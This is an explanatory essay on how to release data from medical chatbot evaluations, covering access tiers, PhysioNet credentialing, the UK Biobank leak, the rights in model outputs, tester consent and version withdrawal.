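The best argument against withholding harmful advice is that anyone with access to a capable model can produce similar text. Wang and colleagues created thousands of wrong medical answers with only GPT-4o and some instructions. *Unlikely Storyteller* also supports this argument, since its main finding is that a short prompt is enough to make a model's advice sound warm and personal. The patients' questions were already public. Keeping the 2,000 replies off the web therefore does little to hinder someone who wants to create fake guidance.

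Sharing the replies only on request hinders people who want to check the advice more than people who want to misuse it. The researchers didn't grade the replies for medical accuracy, so a doctor who could download them might find that the warmer style came with more errors, or with fewer. Other researchers can ask for the files, but a critic may be less willing to ask, and the team can refuse. The Oxford trial's transcripts, by contrast, are open, so anyone can look for dangerous advice that the trial's team missed.

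The argument is much weaker for other parts of a release. A new asthma question written by a model doesn't contaminate a test the way publishing the test's actual questions does. HealthBench's rubrics took the work of 262 physicians, which would be expensive for a developer to reproduce. A model can't generate what a real patient or tester said, except by guessing or repeating something it memorized.

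## Choosing open, gated or restricted access for each file

Developers can limit who can access files containing real testers' words and leave the rest open.

### Five levels of access

| Level | Who can get in | What they agree to | What the publisher can enforce | Cost to an independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | A license, usually without signing anything | Very little beyond asking websites to remove copies | Minutes |
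| Click-through gate | Anyone with an account | Terms on a web page | Closing an account | Minutes, and the publisher learns who they are |
| Credentialed access | People whose identity and research purpose someone has checked | A data use agreement | Bans on users or their institutions | A training course, then weeks or months of waiting |
| Secure analysis environment | Approved people working on an approved project | An agreement that usually involves their institution | Blocking downloads and checking results before they leave | A longer application, and only the tools available inside |
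| Scoring by the publisher | Nobody outside | Rules for submitting a model | Nearly everything, because outsiders never receive the cases | They can't read the cases and have to trust the scores |

PhysioNet, the research data platform that hosts MIMIC and PatientSim, offers open, restricted and credentialed datasets. Users must register and sign a data use agreement to get restricted datasets, and PhysioNet also checks users who want credentialed ones. The restricted level works much like a click-through gate. A gate keeps out most programs that collect web text and gives the publisher a list of people to tell about corrections, but it does little to stop someone who registers under a false name.

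Simulated consultations are harder for the publisher to score than exam questions. For MedMCQA, the publisher can score a file of answers, but a simulated patient has to talk to the model under test, so either the publisher runs the model or the researcher connects it to the publisher's server.

### What PhysioNet checks

To get access to MIMIC, a researcher submits information about themselves and their work for PhysioNet's staff to review. According to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, the required training course is free and approval typically takes one to two weeks. But in June 2026, PhysioNet warned of significant delays because of staffing changes.

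The review also involves a reference. MIT (2025) told students on a machine learning course to name their professor and describe their research area in at least 20 words. These details help show that an applicant is a real person whom someone can vouch for, but checking them is not a detailed review of the applicant's research plan.

Under the license, PhysioNet's users agree to use the data only for scientific research, not to share it, and not to try to identify any person or institution. They must report any details they find that might identify someone, and publish the code behind their papers. Their obligations continue after the agreement ends.

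PhysioNet's staff decide who gets access, so a critic of PatientSim doesn't need permission from the people who built it. This is an advantage over sharing files on request, as the *Unlikely Storyteller* team does. However, a journalist investigating medical chatbots might not qualify, because the license allows only scientific research. The ban on identifying people also rules out the kind of test that Li ran on Anthropic's interviews, so an independent privacy researcher would need separate permission to test how easily patients could be identified.

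To comply with a US Department of Justice rule, PhysioNet blocks access to certain datasets for people who connect from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or who are affiliated with institutions there. PhysioNet said in July 2025 that the restrictions were not a judgment of anyone's research.

PhysioNet's restrictions also cover datasets and models derived from its data. *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (PhysioNet, 2024) tells researchers to treat these as sensitive and, if they share them, to do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source data. Kyung and colleagues followed that rule when they chose credentialed access for PatientSim. A developer who builds simulated patients from MIMIC should therefore expect to publish under MIMIC's terms, even if the conversations seem harmless.

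### Sending restricted records to commercial models

Rescoring often means sending transcripts to a judge model on a company's servers. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) treats this as sharing data with a third party. Its rules cover MIMIC and its derivatives, which include PatientSim's dialogues. Researchers may use an outside service only if they can verify that it doesn't retain the data, train on it or let employees read it.

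PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally instead of using online services. Its *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested specific services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. PhysioNet now endorses none and warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may keep data in logs or caches.

PatientSim's main patient simulator runs on Llama 3.3 70B, which approved users can download, so they can easily comply with the access terms. But Kyung and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the doctor in some conversations and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Anyone repeating those steps needs a suitable agreement with the company that provides the model, which a university might have but a lone researcher probably doesn't. Testing the newest commercial chatbot on PatientSim's patients also requires such an agreement.

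The rules for real patients' data depend heavily on how the data was first released. *Unlikely Storyteller* sent real patients' questions to o3-mini without a formal ethics review, which it considered unnecessary for public, de-identified consultations. To send MIMIC records instead, it would first have had to verify how OpenAI handled the data.

### How UK Biobank's data leaked

Credentialed access depends on users keeping their promises. The best-documented test of that is UK Biobank, which holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. In April 2026, an anonymous tip led the charity to three listings offering participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June and believes nobody bought the data.

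In two of the three cases, someone who wasn't registered on the research project had used a registered colleague's account. Since 2024, most researchers had been able to analyze the data only on UK Biobank's own platform, but they could still download their results. Although the platform's rules prohibited what happened, its software didn't prevent it, and nobody checked whether the downloaded results contained individual participants' records.

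Accidents have exposed data too. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that researchers repeatedly uploaded data to GitHub by mistake, and that UK Biobank issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file had hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. UK Biobank explains that researchers post their analysis code, often because a journal requires it, and can upload the underlying data with it.

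PhysioNet's users face the same hazard because they download files to their own computers and agree to publish their code. PatientSim includes an analysis notebook, a file that can save results alongside the code. Someone who runs it and posts it on GitHub could publish patient profiles without noticing. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to scan new files before posting code on GitHub.

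The number of users matters as much as how carefully the publisher selects them. Suppose each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally posting data in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is

- with 20 users: 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%
- with 1,000 users: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The restrictions let UK Biobank trace the listings to approved projects and ban the institutions involved, which it couldn't have done with an open download. UK Biobank also knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a participant without that person's cooperation. But the Guardian identified one cooperating volunteer from two easily known facts, so the lack of known cases doesn't mean identification is difficult.

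That record is even less reassuring for PatientSim. UK Biobank says it removes rare occupations and free text from clinical notes before researchers see the data, but PatientSim's profiles include occupations, details from notes and the admission number.

A secure environment with proper checks would stop more leaks, but it can delay researchers' work. UK Biobank closed its platform on April 23 and notified 28,582 researchers, some of whom had theses or conference papers due. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads of results. On September 14, a user was still asking when work could resume. UK Biobank has also paused applications for new projects and aims to reopen them in late 2026.

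Judge rationales would be especially awkward to study in a secure environment. Staff can quickly check a table of averages before releasing it, but they would have to read every rationale for private details. The judge would also have to run inside the environment, which excludes most commercial models. For 170 coded profiles, credentialed access seems a reasonable compromise. A secure environment makes more sense for unedited conversations with real patients, where a single leak could reveal much more.

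### Rights in the text

A release with no privacy problem can still raise legal questions, because a transcript contains text from at least two models. The MedPI paper doesn't name the model that generated the patient's half of each conversation, so readers can't tell whose terms apply to that text.

The relevant terms are those that applied when the developers generated the text. For MedPI, that was probably in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms at the time gave customers whatever rights the company had in the outputs, and Google didn't claim ownership of them. All three companies barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Publishing a transcript for others to check is very different from training a rival chatbot on it, but a reader could use a public file to train one.

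Open-weight models come with their own licenses. Meta's license for Llama 3.3 lets people train other models on the model's outputs, but anyone who distributes a model trained this way has to begin its name with "Llama". OpenAI released GPT OSS 120b under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no such condition.

A dataset's publisher can license only the rights it has. It can release its code under an open-source license and a rubric its staff wrote under a Creative Commons license, which lets others reuse the work if they give credit. A Creative Commons license on the transcripts may cover little, because US copyright doesn't protect text that a model wrote without human authorship. It also can't release readers from their own agreements with OpenAI or Google.

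A publisher that wants to ban training on its transcripts can't rely on copyright alone. A click-through gate is more useful because each user must accept the ban to get access, though the ban still won't bind someone who finds a copy elsewhere.

The transcripts should therefore have their own notice that names the model behind each message, grants whatever rights the publisher holds, and warns that the model companies' terms may limit training. Developers should save a copy of each company's terms on the day they run the evaluation, since the terms can change before publication.

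### Consent from testers and clinicians

Doctors and lay testers may own the copyright in what they write, so a developer needs their permission to publish it as well as their consent to the privacy risk. The form should ask separately about:

- publishing their exact words, or only an edited version
- open access, or access only for approved researchers
- use of the text to train AI models
- what happens if they change their mind, and by what date they have to say so

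General consent to "research" is a weak basis for an open release. The ICO's *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains that consent can sometimes cover broader areas of related research if researchers follow the relevant ethical standards. Someone who downloads an open file may not be doing research. Credentialed access fits this kind of consent much better, because its users have agreed to use the data only for research.

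On PatientSim's release page, Kyung and colleagues declare no ethical concerns but don't describe what the doctors agreed to. A sentence about this would help anyone deciding how to quote the doctors' words.

Letting testers choose whether to publish their conversations openly can distort the public data, because people may be less willing to publish an upsetting conversation. Suppose 80 of 100 testers agree to open publication, and the chatbot failed eight of them. The other 20 refuse, and it failed eight of those too. Readers of the open transcripts would see a failure rate of 10%, when the rate across all 100 testers is 16%. The developer can correct this by publishing the overall rate and stating how many transcripts are missing.

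### Splitting a release

A developer can choose a separate access level for each file. Bridge2AI-Voice, a dataset of voice recordings linked to health information, does this. PhysioNet hosts measurements computed from the recordings, but researchers who want the raw audio have to apply to a committee and get their institution's approval. Similarly, a developer could release the scores from a medical evaluation with fewer restrictions than the transcripts.

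| Split | Reanalysis | Rescoring | Rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and rubric open, transcripts credentialed, patients private | Anyone | Approved users | Only the publisher |
| Scores, rubric, transcripts and simulator open for most patients, with the other patients private | Anyone, for the open patients | Anyone, for the open patients | Anyone with the open patients; only the publisher with the others |
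| Scores and rubric open, transcripts in a secure environment, patients private | Anyone | Approved users, with a judge that runs inside | Only the publisher |
| Averages open, everything else credentialed | Approved users | Approved users | Approved users, with models that meet the data rules |

Open scores are useful even to people who later need the transcripts. A researcher could find the 50 conversations with the lowest safety scores, check whether they involve one model or several, and then decide whether applying for access is worth the wait.

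For this to work, the open and restricted files need the same random code for each patient. If the patients are real, the developer should keep age, ethnicity and diagnosis out of the open file. Otherwise, if a user leaked the transcripts, anyone could combine them with those details.

Judge rationales and prompts that quote restricted text can expose it if they are released with fewer restrictions. The simplest rule is to give each file at least as much protection as the most sensitive text it quotes.

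### Two releases, file by file

The table applies these points to a release like MedPI and to one like the part of PatientSim in which real doctors interview the patients.

| File | Invented patients, no human speakers | Hospital patients, real doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Open for most patients; the rest private for future tests | Credentialed, under the source's agreement |
| Patient identifiers | A random code in every file | A new random code; the table linking it to admission numbers in a separate file with tighter access |
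| Transcripts | Open, with placeholders for patients' names and for dangerous details | Credentialed, with the doctors' consent and placeholders for real names |
| Scores | Open for each conversation | Credentialed for each conversation; open averages, with small groups merged |
| Rationales | Open, except for private patients | Credentialed, after a search for details removed from the transcripts |
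| Prompts | Open, except for private patients' details | Open templates; credentialed if they contain a patient's details |
| Code | Open | Open, after removing saved results and admission numbers |

The biggest change for a release like MedPI would be opening most of the patient records and the simulator, so that outsiders could rerun the test. Some records should stay private because developers could train on the open ones.

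A table with only a random code, a model name and a score would reveal very little about hospital patients and could probably be open without much risk. But PhysioNet's guidelines make no exception for such tables, so a developer using MIMIC should ask before posting one elsewhere.

Prompts and code deserve a more careful check than they usually get, because a developer may paste a real patient's history into a prompt as an example and forget about it. In November 2026, PhysioNet released a tool that checks a dataset for possible identifiers before submission. Such a tool can help find a phone number, but someone still has to read the examples for details that could together identify a patient.

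### Corrections and withdrawal

Errors are easiest to fix before publication. PhysioNet can give a journal's reviewers a private link to a submitted dataset, and it sometimes agrees to delay downloads until a set date.

Nobody can edit a PhysioNet dataset after publication. To change it, the developer has to publish a new version, and PhysioNet can block downloads of the old one if necessary. A paper that used version 1.0.0 of PatientSim will therefore always refer to the same files. Developers who publish elsewhere can do the same by numbering each version and listing what changed, why, and which results it affects.

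The right response depends on the mistake. If a program assigned some scores to the wrong model, the old version should stay available so that readers can see how the error affected earlier papers. If a transcript contains a real patient's phone number, the developer should block access to the old version immediately.

Publishing a new version can reveal what the developer removed. If one of four clinicians withdraws and the developer deletes that person's ratings, anyone who has both versions can compare them and see exactly what the clinician wrote. Blocking access to the old version limits this comparison to people who already have a copy, and combining several changes in one update makes the reason for each deletion less obvious.

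The publisher can't recall copies that people have downloaded. An agreement may require users to delete them, but the publisher has to rely on their word. UK Biobank found that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before it changed its policy in 2024. About 700 institutions whose agreements had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies. After the Xianyu listings, 158 participants had confirmed by May 22, 2026 that they wanted to withdraw. UK Biobank can remove their data from its own platform, but it can't be sure of removing it from every copy.

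If a file is open to download, the publisher doesn't know who has copies and can't ask them to delete the data of a participant who withdraws. Consent forms should therefore explain that withdrawal after publication affects only future versions. A developer who is unsure about a file can start with credentialed access and open it later, once others have examined it for problems.
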